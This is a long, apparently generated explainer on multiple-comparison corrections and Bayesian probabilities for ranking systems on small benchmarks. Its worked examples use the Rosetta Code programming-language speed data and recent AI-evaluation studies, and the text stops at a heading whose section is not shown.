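# Comparing many systems on a small benchmark: posterior probabilities, corrected significance tests and the choice of prior

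## Comparing systems in pairs on a small benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that several systems all attempt. The systems may be programming languages, database engines or AI models, and the result may be a running time, a score, or a pass or fail. To find out which systems differ, analysts usually compare them two at a time. With *k* systems there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Eight systems make 28 pairs, and on a small benchmark each of those comparisons uses a few dozen tasks at most.

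There are two accepted ways to decide which system in each pair is faster. The analyst can test each pair for a difference, requiring stronger evidence because there are many tests, or calculate for each pair the probability that one system is faster than the other. The two methods can give quite different lists of winners. Furia, Feldt and Torkar (2018), in *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, applied both to the running times of programs in eight languages. They found a clear difference in as few as 7 of the 28 pairs with the first method and in 18 to 22 with the second.

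More tasks would reduce the disagreement, but good tasks are expensive, as in AI evaluation today. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list tests of language models with 15 competition mathematics problems (AIME), 20 questions on the use of software tools (LangChain) and 75 machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench). They attribute the small sizes to the price of expert labels. For example, a set of 510 annotated contracts cost about $2 million. Human baselines add to the cost. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering with only 7 tasks, 61 experts worked eight hours each, according to *Buildrix* (2026).

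Generating tasks automatically is cheaper than having experts write them, but the generated tasks may be of a different kind. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) uses 37 expert-written tasks and 47 generated ones. AI agents averaged 1.88 out of 4 on the expert-written tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones, so the paper does not treat the generated tasks as an extension of the originals. The number of pairs being compared also keeps rising. For example, *DeltaScience* (2026) compares 55 pairs of AI configurations on 65 tasks.

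### The Rosetta Code data

Rosetta Code is a wiki where volunteers post solutions to the same programming tasks in hundreds of languages. Nanz and Furia (2014) took a snapshot of it in June 2014 for *A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code* and chose eight languages: C, C#, F#, Go, Haskell, Java, Python and Ruby. Their collection held 7,087 programs for 745 tasks, but most tasks were too vague or too trivial to time. For the main speed comparison, they kept 46 computing-intensive tasks, such as sorting a long list or solving the N-queens puzzle, and gave every program the same large input.

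They ran each program six times and discarded the first timing, because languages such as Java load a virtual machine from disk on the first run. They averaged the other five. They excluded programs that took longer than three minutes. Where a language had several solutions to a task, they used the fastest in the main comparison.

Volunteers do not solve every task in every language, so each pair of languages has its own set of shared tasks. C and Go share 37. The seven pairs that involve F# share between 11 and 14 tasks each, and the other 21 pairs share between 19 and 37. Only 6 tasks have a usable solution in all eight languages, so a method that must compare all eight together has only 48 running times to use. If C beats Go on one set of tasks and Go beats F# on another, the ranking C, Go, F# is not based on a single set of tasks.

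Nanz and Furia discuss several limits of the data themselves: the tasks lean towards algorithms, the programs are short, and they compiled them with mostly default settings. Three further features of the design bear on the pairwise comparisons:

- Taking the fastest solution favours languages with many contributors, since more attempts give more chances of a fast one. Across all tasks the study had 1,319 Python files and 426 F# files.
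- The three-minute limit removes the slowest programs. If every Ruby solution to a task timed out, the task vanished from Ruby's comparisons, which flatters Ruby.
- Sixteen of the 46 tasks are sorting algorithms. A language that handles large arrays well gets credit for it up to sixteen times, so 37 shared tasks carry less information than 37 unrelated ones would.

### Pairing by task and choosing a scale

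Running times vary far more between tasks than between languages. In the same language, one program may take a hundredth of a second and another two minutes. If an analyst pooled each language's times and compared the two groups, that spread would hide most differences in speed. Pairing avoids this because the analyst records the difference between two systems on each task, so only the advantage of one system over the other varies from task to task.

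The difference still needs a scale. Three invented tasks show how much depends on it:

| Task | System A | System B | Speedup of A over B | Log speedup | Signed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 5 | 1.61 | −0.8 |
| Medium | 2 s | 10 s | 5 | 1.61 | −0.8 |
| Long | 100 s | 60 s | 0.6 | −0.51 | +0.4 |

B has a much lower total running time, 70.5 s against 102.1 s, but the long task alone determines this result. Comparing speedups, where a speedup is the ratio of the two running times on one task, gives each task equal weight. However, averaging speedups can mislead. A system that is twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another has speedups of 2 and 0.5, whose mean of 1.25 wrongly suggests that it is faster overall. The log speedup, the natural logarithm of the ratio, avoids this problem because the two values become 0.69 and −0.69, which average to 0. On this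 scale, 0 means equal speed and 0.20 means about 22% faster.

Furia and colleagues used another repair, a signed ratio that always lies between −1 and 1. For running times *a* and *b* it is

sign(*a* − *b*) × (1 − min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*)).

With 2 s for the first language and 10 s for the second, the size is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and the sign is negative because the first language is faster. To recover the speedup, divide 1 by 1 minus the size: 1/0.2 = 5. (Nanz and Furia use the phrase "signed ratio" for a different quantity, the larger of two median times over the smaller, which has no upper bound.)

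A bounded scale is convenient to model, but it compresses large differences. A tenfold speedup has size 0.90 and a hundredfold speedup 0.99, so they differ by about as much as equal speed and 10% faster. In the table, the mean log speedup of 0.90 corresponds to A being about 2.5 times as fast, while the mean signed ratio of −0.4 corresponds to about 1.7 times.

The scale probably affects the published results too. Nanz and Furia divided both times by the fastest time for the task, then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the task-by-task differences by size and checks whether the high ranks favour one side. Furia and colleagues describe the same test on the running times themselves, where a slow task gets a high rank merely for being slow. For Go against Java, the p-value (defined below) was 0.0135 in the first study and 0.451 in the second. For F# against Java, it fell from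 0.158 to 0.008.

Ratios of running times break down when a measured time is zero. Nanz and Furia also timed 50 "everyday" tasks, on which many programs finished too quickly to measure, and several of the ratios of medians were infinite. The computing-intensive tasks avoid most of this problem.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Rerunning a program on the same task shows how noisy the measurement is, but not whether the program's advantage carries over to other tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the rule as "the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation". An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about tasks in general therefore has to use the number of tasks, not the number of runs, as the sample size.

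*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two configurations of an AI coding system each attempted five tasks three times. The analysis merged the three repeats into one score per task, leaving five paired observations. The *t* statistic, the mean difference divided by its standard error, was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five observations. Counting the repeats separately, as fifteen observations, would have lowered the threshold to 2.145, so a value of 2.41 would have been significant even though the evidence still came from only five tasks.

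The same confusion can make an interval look more precise than it is. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), the evaluators ran one AI agent three times on 26 engineering tasks. Redrawing the runs but not the tasks gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score. This narrow interval describes the agent's consistency on those 26 tasks, so the evaluators made a second calculation that redrew the tasks as well.

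Repeated runs are still useful, especially for systems whose output varies from run to run. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), as described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared single scores from two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. The tests had correctly detected that two runs differed, but the methods were the same. Nanz and Furia's five timings per program remove most of the timing noise but do not increase the number of shared tasks.

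### Tests, posterior probabilities and intervals

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the two systems do not differ. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose two languages share six tasks and the first is faster on all six. If the languages did not differ, each would be equally likely to be faster on any task, so the p-value is the probability that either language would be faster on all six, 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. The analyst fixes a threshold in advance, called the significance level and commonly set at 0.05. If the p-value falls below it, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and declares the difference statistically significant. With a threshold of 0.05, the analyst will make a false claim at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

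A p-value of 0.031 does not mean that there is a 3.1% probability that the languages are equally fast. Furia and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a tool that checks programs for a certain kind of error. The tool is right 99% of the time on both sound and faulty programs, but only 1% of programs are sound. Out of 10,000 programs, it correctly passes 99 of the 100 sound ones and wrongly passes 99 of the 9,900 faulty ones, so a program that passes has only a 50% chance of being sound. Calculating that chance requires knowing how common sound programs are, as well as how reliable the tool is.

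Bayesian analysis includes that missing number as the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, here 1%. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, here 99%. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data, here 50%. When the question is speed, the hypotheses are all the values the true speedup could take, so the prior and posterior are distributions over those values. The share of the posterior on one side of "no difference" is the probability that one system is faster. This is the probability most readers wanted from the p-value, but it depends on the choice of prior.

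Both approaches also produce intervals of plausible values for the true difference, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, while a 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value, given the model and the prior. Furia and colleagues call their credible intervals "uncertainty intervals". A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching 95% confidence interval excludes zero. On small samples, confidence intervals from the usual formulas can miss the true value more often than they should, as Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of AI evaluations.

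### Twenty-eight tests at once

A 5% risk of a false claim is a property of one test. Suppose none of the eight languages differed in speed and the analyst ran all 28 tests at the 0.05 level. Each test would have a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance that all 28 found nothing would be 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24, and the probability of at least one false claim would be

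1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁸ ≈ 0.76.

The 28 tests are not independent, because each language takes part in seven of them. One well-tuned C program can bias all seven comparisons with C in its favor. False claims therefore tend to cluster, which lowers the probability of making at least one but means that there are more of them when they occur. The expected number of false claims is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 with or without independence. Both the probability and the expected number assume that no pair truly differs, which is hard to believe of C and Python. Each pair that does differ leaves one fewer opportunity for a false claim.

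## Testing every pair and correcting for the number of tests

Every correction starts from a list of p-values, one for each pair. Nanz and Furia calculated theirs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired data and does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends the same test for comparing two machine-learning classifiers.

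The analyst takes the difference between two systems on each shared task, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that each system won. Suppose the log speedups of A over B on six tasks are 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. B won only the last task, which has the second smallest difference, so B's total is 2 and A's is 19. If the systems did not differ, each rank would be equally likely to go to A or to B, which makes 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. B's total is 2 or less in three of them, when B wins nothing, only the task ranked 1, or only the task ranked 2. Three more patterns favor B just as strongly, so the p-value is 6/64 = 0.094. A test that only counted wins would give 14/64 = 0.22, because it ignores how small B's one win was.

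The calculation assumes that if two systems are equally fast, a difference of a given size is equally likely to favor either one. Log speedups usually come closer to satisfying this assumption than differences in seconds do. Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a p-value that a few slow tasks have distorted.

### The 28 p-values

Seventeen of Furia and colleagues' 28 p-values are below 0.05. The table lists these from smallest to largest, with the faster language first in each pair. The study gives p-values to three decimals, but dividing its Bonferroni-corrected values by 28 gives a fourth decimal. The study used Cliff's delta for the direction of each difference. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how often one language's running times are smaller than the other's. The last three columns show the largest p-value that counts as significant at each rank under three correction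 methods, which are explained below.

| Rank | Faster over slower | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | C over C#, Go, Haskell, Java, Python, Ruby | 0.0003 or less | 0.0018–0.0022 | 0.0018–0.0107 | 0.0005–0.0027 |
| 7 | Java over Ruby | 0.0009 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 | 0.0032 |
| 8 | Go over Ruby | 0.0030 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 0.0036 |
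| 9 | Go over C# | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0161 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | Go over Python | 0.0064 | 0.0026 | 0.0179 | 0.0045 |
| 11 | Java over Python | 0.0071 | 0.0028 | 0.0196 | 0.0050 |
| 12 | Java over F# | 0.0076 | 0.0029 | 0.0214 | 0.0055 |
| 13 | C over F# | 0.0128 | 0.0031 | 0.0232 | 0.0059 |
| 14 | C# over Ruby | 0.0158 | 0.0033 | 0.0250 | 0.0064 |
| 15 | Go over Haskell | 0.0252 | 0.0036 | 0.0268 | 0.0068 |
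| 16 | Go over F# | 0.0303 | 0.0038 | 0.0286 | 0.0073 |
| 17 | C# over Python | 0.0418 | 0.0042 | 0.0304 | 0.0077 |

The other eleven pairs are Haskell–Java (0.064), Python–Ruby (0.090), C#–Java (0.140), C#–Haskell (0.142), C#–F# (0.182), Haskell–Ruby (0.233), Haskell–Python (0.334), Go–Java (0.451), F#–Ruby (0.695), F#–Python (0.875) and F#–Haskell (0.929). None of them can become significant after correction, because a correction only makes the requirement stricter.

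### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 tests, the limit for each pair is 0.05/28 = 0.0018, and seven pairs have p-values below it: C over every language except F#, and Java over Ruby. Many papers instead print "adjusted" p-values, which are multiplied by 28 and compared with 0.05. This is the same test.

The correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim among all the tests. This probability is never more than the sum of the probabilities of a false claim in each test. Even if all 28 pairs were truly equal, that sum would be 28 × 0.05/28 = 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

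Correcting for the number of tests reduces power, the chance of detecting differences that exist. For example, C was about eight times as fast as F# on the median shared task and about 1.6 times as fast as Go, but only the difference between C and Go remains significant after the Bonferroni correction. C and Go share 37 tasks, while F# shares at most 14 with any other language. With so few tasks, the handful on which F# was faster than C is enough to keep the p-value at 0.013.

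Some of the lost power is recoverable at no cost in false claims. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proposed testing the p-values in order, starting with the smallest:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/28. If it is larger, stop and claim nothing.
2. Otherwise claim that difference and compare the next p-value with 0.05/27, then the next with 0.05/26, and so on.
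3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and make no claim about that pair or any pair after it.

To prove this, suppose 10 of the 28 pairs are truly equal. By the same addition of probabilities, there is at most a 5% chance that any of those 10 has a p-value of 0.05/10 or less. If none does, then when the procedure reaches the first of them, it has passed at most the 18 pairs that really differ, so at least 10 pairs remain and the limit is 0.05/10 or lower. The pair's p-value is above that limit, so the procedure stops before making a false claim. The same proof works for any other number of equal pairs, and again it doesn't require the tests to be independent.

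On the language data, the first seven pairs are significant under Holm's procedure. The eighth, Go over Ruby, is not, because its p-value of 0.0030 is above the limit of 0.05/21 = 0.0024 (its adjusted p-value is 0.062). The same seven differences are significant under Bonferroni's correction, because Holm's limit rises only from 0.0018 to 0.0024 after seven steps.

The gain is larger when many differences are obvious. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests, of which four have no effect, four have a very large effect and two have a moderate one. The probability of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with the stepwise version. The stepwise version finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, so Holm recommended it wherever analysts would otherwise use Bonferroni. However, confidence intervals built to match Holm's procedure are no narrower than Bonferroni's.

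### Benjamini-Hochberg

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the expected share of false claims among the claims made, with the share set to 0 when there are no claims. If no pair differs, every claim is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. If some pairs do differ, it is the same or lower, so a rule that controls only the false discovery rate can be more permissive.

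Their procedure starts from the largest p-value and works down. With *m* tests and a target rate *q*, the limit for the p-value at rank *i* is *iq*/*m*. The analyst finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then claims that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. For the languages, *m* = 28 and *q* = 0.05. The p-values at ranks 28 down to 17 all exceed their limits. Rank 16, Go over F#, fails narrowly, with 0.0303 against a limit of 0.0286. Rank 15, Go over Haskell, passes with 0.0252 against 0.0268, so the analyst claims 15 differences. These are the seven found by Holm's procedure plus Go over Ruby, C#, Python and Haskell, Java over Python and F#, C over F#, and C# over Ruby.

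These limits come from an estimate of the share of claims that are false. If the analyst claimed a difference for every pair with a p-value up to 0.0252, the 28 tests would produce at most 28 × 0.0252 = 0.71 false claims on average, which is 4.7% of the 15 claims. Raising the cut-off to 0.0303 would add one claim and raise that maximum to 0.85, or 5.3% of 16. The procedure uses the cut-off that gives the most claims while keeping this estimate at 5% or below.

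The false discovery rate is an average over repeated uses of the procedure, including uses that produce many more or many fewer claims, as the statistician Ernst Wit pointed out in the discussion printed with Benjamini (2010), *Discovering the false discovery rate*. A target of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of these 15 claims are wrong. An exercise in *Multiple testing* (2026) shows that even if a method keeps the rate at 5%, the probability that at least half of the claims in a single study are false could be as high as 10%, and the probability that at least a fifth are false could be as high as 25%.

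### When the tests depend on each other

The 28 language pairs give 378 pairs of tests, and in 168 of these the two tests share a language. If the languages' results vary equally from task to task, two tests that share a language have a correlation of 1/2 or −1/2. Bonferroni and Holm are valid whatever the correlation, but whether Benjamini-Hochberg is valid depends on the kind of correlation.

The 1995 proof covers independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a higher value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. One-sided comparisons of several systems with a single reference system meet that condition, but comparisons of all pairs do not, because one statistic can rise as another falls. For example, if Go's programs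 happen to be unusually fast on the shared tasks, Go looks better against Ruby and C looks worse against Go.

Benjamini and Yekutieli left the all-pairs case open, noting that the error rate had stayed under control in simulations. Nine years later, Benjamini still listed it as a theoretical puzzle. *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contains a proof for comparisons of group means that also counts claims in the wrong direction as errors. However, the proof holds only in the limit of large problems and assumes a separate sample for each group. The Rosetta Code data has paired tasks, gaps and as few as 11 tasks in a pair, so the proof supports the 15 claims only by analogy.

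The procedure can fail to control the false discovery rate for two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed statistics, although statisticians had long believed that it controls the rate for any correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, published a counterexample, with a proof that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro produced and Dobriban checked. With a target of 0.01, the actual rate is above 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough. The excess is small and hard to reach in practice. Even with 20,000 tests, Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculated a rate of 0.0102. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) adds that a low enough target keeps the rate small for any correlations between normally distributed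 statistics, although the target may have to be much lower than the rate the analyst wants.

Correlation between tests affects the share of false claims in an individual study more than the average share across studies. In a simulation by Sun with 10,000 tests and a typical correlation of 0.1, the average share was almost the same as with independent tests, but the standard deviation across data sets rose from 13% to 58% of that average. The 28 language tests have a typical correlation of about 0.33 if the languages are equally variable. Sun's formulas apply to weak correlation and very large numbers of tests, so they can't be used to calculate how much the share varies here. One unrepresentative set of Go programs could account for several of Go's four wins among the 15 claims.

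Analysts who want a proven guarantee can use Benjamini and Yekutieli's version, which is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 3.93 for 28 tests, so the target falls from 0.05 to 0.0127. On the language data, it finds eight significant differences: the seven from Holm's procedure and Go over Ruby. Furia and colleagues did not run it, although R's standard function p.adjust includes both versions, as *Multiple testing* notes. The ordinary version's seven additional findings are reasonable given the simulation evidence, but no proof covers them for data of this shape.

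### Procedures that use the links between pairs

Holm's procedure allows for any combination of true and false hypotheses, but some combinations are impossible when every pair is compared. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so three systems can have three equal pairs, one, or none, but not two. Once one pair is found to differ, at most one of the other two can be equal, so each can be tested at the full 0.05, whereas Holm's procedure would test the next pair at 0.025.

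In 1986 Juliet Shaffer turned this into a general procedure that divides 0.05 by the largest number of pairs that could still be equal. For eight languages that number starts at 28. Once one pair is declared different, at most seven languages can all be equal, so the number falls to 21. The limit therefore rises to 0.0024 at the second step, whereas Holm's reaches 0.0024 only at the eighth. The eighth pair is the one that matters here, and it fails under both procedures because they have the same limit at that step.

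A finer version takes account of which pairs have already been claimed to differ. After seven claims, F# is the only language that can still equal C, and Java and Ruby cannot be equal. At most 15 pairs can still be equal, which happens if all the languages except C and Ruby are equally fast. The limit becomes 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and Go over Ruby passes with a p-value of 0.0030. The next pair, Go over C#, fails with 0.0060, so this version claims eight differences while still controlling the family-wise error rate.

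This reasoning works only if equality carries over from pair to pair, as it does for the mean log speedup over one population of tasks. In Rosetta Code, each pair has its own set of shared tasks, so Go and Ruby could be equal on their set, and Ruby and F# on theirs, without Go and F# being equal on a third. An analyst could use the eighth claim only after arguing that the different sets are samples of the same kind of task.

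Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's 2005 procedure estimates the dependence between the tests from the data. The analyst calculates a statistic for each pair, shifts the data so that no pair differs, then repeatedly redraws whole tasks at random and records the largest of the 28 statistics each time. The limit is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The analyst declares every pair above it different, then repeats the calculation with the remaining pairs until no more pass. Each redrawn task includes the times of all its languages, so the redrawn statistics are correlated in the same way as the real ones. When the correlations are strong, the limit is lower than Bonferroni's.

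*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives a general proof that stepwise procedures such as these control the family-wise error rate if each single step controls the error in a limited sense and the limits never become stricter as claims accumulate. However, estimating the dependence works poorly on a very small benchmark. Redrawing a dozen tasks many times adds no new tasks, so the estimated limit can be well off.

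### A minimum number of tasks

With few tasks, a correction can make it impossible to claim any difference, however large. The Wilcoxon test gives its smallest p-value when one system wins every task. Under the null hypothesis, the 2ⁿ patterns of wins and losses on n tasks are equally likely, and only two are this extreme, one for each system, so the smallest possible exact two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

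With 10 shared tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024 = 0.00195, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00179 for 28 pairs. No pair can reach significance, even if one language is a thousand times faster than the other on all ten tasks. Holm's procedure starts with the same limit, so no pair can pass that either. With 11 tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00098, and a significant difference becomes possible.

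| Systems | Pairs | Bonferroni limit | Fewest tasks for any claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0500 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 11 |
| 11 | 55 | 0.0009 | 12 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.0003 | 13 |

With eight systems, a pair must share at least 11 tasks for the corrected test to find a difference. If it shares exactly 11, one system must win all of them. A single loss, even on the task with the smallest difference, doubles the p-value to 0.00195, which is above the corrected threshold. The seven pairs with F# share between 11 and 14 tasks, so Bonferroni had almost no chance of finding a difference in them. Its failure to find one is not evidence that F# matches the other languages.

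Software can raise the minimum further, because many programs replace the exact calculation with a normal approximation, at least for larger samples or when there are ties. For ten wins out of ten, the approximation gives about 0.005 instead of 0.002, and with eight systems no pair can pass the Bonferroni correction on fewer than 13 tasks. Analysts with fewer than about 20 shared tasks should request the exact version.

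The smallest possible p-value is less of an obstacle with Benjamini-Hochberg because the limit rises with the number of small p-values. With ten tasks, two pairs at the smallest possible value are enough for both to be significant. With six tasks, one system would have to beat the other on every task in 18 of the 28 pairs. The p-value of a paired *t*-test has no minimum and keeps shrinking as the differences become larger and more consistent, but with ten tasks the test relies heavily on the differences following a normal distribution.

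### Testing all systems at once

Another tradition begins with one overall test of whether any of the systems differ, and compares pairs only if the answer is yes. Demšar recommends the Friedman test for this purpose. It ranks the *k* systems from 1 to *k* within each of *N* tasks and calculates each system's mean rank *R*. If no systems differ, each mean rank should be close to (*k* + 1)/2. The statistic adds up the squared departures:

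12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × Σ (*R* − (*k* + 1)/2)².

For eight systems, the Friedman statistic averages 7 when none differ, and a value above about 14.1 is significant at the 0.05 level. Because the test ranks systems within each task, large differences in running time between tasks do not affect the result.

Furia and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test and could include only the 6 tasks with a solution in all eight languages. The test showed a significant difference somewhere among the languages (p = 0.002). However, it ranks all the running times together instead of comparing the languages within each task, so a language's ranks depended partly on how long the tasks take in any language.

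At the 0.05 level, two of the four follow-up tests found 2 differing pairs each, one found 3, and a pairwise Wilcoxon test with Benjamini-Hochberg correction found 5. None found any at the 0.01 level. All of the pairs involved C except Go–Python and Go–Ruby, which only the pairwise Wilcoxon test found. That test must also have ignored the pairing, because a signed-rank test on six tasks cannot give a p-value below 0.031, and Benjamini-Hochberg could not then have found exactly five pairs. The drop from 15 pairs to between 2 and 5 is due much more to discarding most of the tasks than to the procedures' different error rates.

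Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small language models on the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions, with accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1%. An overall test that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave a p-value of 0.013. A test that matched answers by question gave 0.0005, as did the Friedman test. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly without correction and 3 after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 under a different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034.

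Mandujano Reyes recommends always running the overall test first. It is a useful summary, but Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate without it. The overall test also does not replace these corrections. Suppose C is much faster than seven other languages that are all equally fast. The overall test will almost certainly be significant because of C. If the analyst then compares every pair without correction, 21 of the tests are between equally fast languages, and if those tests were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

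In follow-up tests that compare mean ranks, whether C differs significantly from Go can depend on whether Ruby was in the study, because two systems' ranks on a task move further apart when a third system finishes between them. Pairwise Wilcoxon tests use only the two systems' own results.

### Whether to correct, and for which tests

Some statisticians reject corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons, and Benjamini and Hochberg noted in 1995 that others still recommended testing each comparison on its own. One objection is that whether a difference counts as significant depends on how many other systems are in the study. In a study of six languages, with 15 pairs, Bonferroni's limit would be 0.0033, and Go's advantage over Ruby, with a p-value of 0.0030, would be significant. Adding a seventh language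 would lower the limit to 0.0024, and the same result would no longer be significant, although the data for Go and Ruby had not changed. Corrections also cause analysts to miss real differences, which can be as harmful as claiming false ones.

The usual reply is that a correction accounts for how a result came to the reader's attention. Reporting or highlighting only the significant findings changes what their p-values mean, a problem Benjamini calls selective inference. A reader who wanted to know about Go and Ruby before the study can reasonably use the uncorrected p-value of 0.0030, but one who noticed the pair because it stood out among 28 is looking at a selected result, and extreme results become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. This argument supports some correction but not necessarily a strict one. Benjamini presents the false discovery rate as a middle course between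 ignoring the problem and the "'panic' FWER approach", his name for family-wise control.

Correcting for the number of tests is still useful even if, as some object, no two languages are ever exactly equally fast and there are no true null hypotheses to reject by mistake. An analyst can still claim that the slower language is faster. When the true difference is tiny, an uncorrected test makes that mistake up to 2.5% of the time, or up to 0.7 times on average over 28 pairs. Bonferroni protects against this without further adjustment, because testing both directions separately makes 56 one-sided tests at 0.05/56 each, which is the same as 28 two-sided tests at 0.05/28.

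Benjamini and Hochberg reserve family-wise control for conclusions that one false claim would probably overturn, such as choosing one new treatment because it beat the standard one. Their main example for controlling the false discovery rate instead is a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. The comparison of deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.013 at its rank. They considered the milder standard appropriate because a few false claims among several benefits would not make the new treatment worse overall. The same reasoning supports using it for a general map of which languages tend to be faster, but not for replacing a company's main language because of one comparison.

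Furia and colleagues regard the choice of correction as a weakness of the whole approach. They say strict corrections are safer but likely to remove any significant finding, while mild ones may be chosen arbitrarily. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, also finds no clear guidelines for choosing among the many procedures. Analysts can avoid being accused of choosing arbitrarily if they state before seeing the data which type of error would be worse, but many benchmark studies do not say what decision their results are meant to inform.

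After choosing a correction procedure, researchers must still decide which tests to correct together. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a dispute over this choice in a study of children exposed to low levels of lead. The researchers had compared 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing and reaction times. Controlling the family-wise error rate within each group left 6 significant effects. Critics wanted all 35 outcomes treated as one family, which left 2. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found 9 either way. It is less sensitive to the grouping because its thresholds depend on the proportion of tests with small p-values, so enlarging the family makes them only slightly stricter if the added tests have a similar proportion of real effects.

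The tests in the language study could also be grouped in several ways. Nanz and Furia compared languages on running time, lines of code, program size, memory use, page faults and runtime failures. Testing all 28 pairs on each of the six measures would give a family of 168 tests and a Bonferroni limit of 0.0003. The six wins for C in the top rows of the table would still be significant, but Java's win over Ruby would not.

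Correcting for fewer tests can make more differences significant. Wainer distinguishes comparing all pairs from comparing one chosen system with its competitors, which takes far fewer tests. If the study had set out only to compare C with the other seven languages, Holm's procedure would have tested the largest of the seven p-values at 0.05. C's advantage over F#, with a p-value of 0.0128, would then be significant, and C would be significantly faster than every other language. The analyst would have to choose C as the reference before seeing the times. Choosing it because it came out fastest uses the results of all 28 comparisons, so the correction has to cover them all.

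## Calculating the probability that one system is faster

Where a corrected test gives a yes or no for each pair, a Bayesian analysis gives a probability. To calculate it, the analyst has to choose a quantity to estimate, a likelihood and a prior. In the example used throughout this section, systems A and B share eight tasks, with these log speedups of A over B:

0.45, 0.10, 0.30, −0.15, 0.25, 0.40, −0.05, 0.30

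A was faster on six tasks, by a factor of up to 1.57. On A's worst task, B was 1.16 times as fast as A.

### Choosing what to estimate

The natural quantity to estimate is the average log speedup over all tasks of the same kind as these eight. The eight values average 0.20, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.22. Averaging the logs and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the speedups (the *n*th root of their product). *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends this mean because it equals the ratio of the two systems' geometric mean running times. When every system's results are expressed relative to a common baseline, the choice of baseline can change the ranking under an arithmetic or harmonic mean, but not under the geometric mean (*One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, 2026).

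Using a different average can change which system ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents speed up existing programs. Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra came first on a score that ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean.

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects summarizing results with a single overall speedup. Its example is a speedup of 1.05 on a program that runs for three days and a speedup of 3 on one that runs for three seconds. The geometric mean is 1.77, but the speedups save about 3.4 hours on the long program and two seconds on the short one. Someone who pays for computing time should compare total running times instead.

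The average also depends on the kind of task. Nanz and Furia found that C was faster than every other language on the computing-intensive tasks, but not significantly faster than Go or Haskell on the everyday tasks.

### From the data to a posterior

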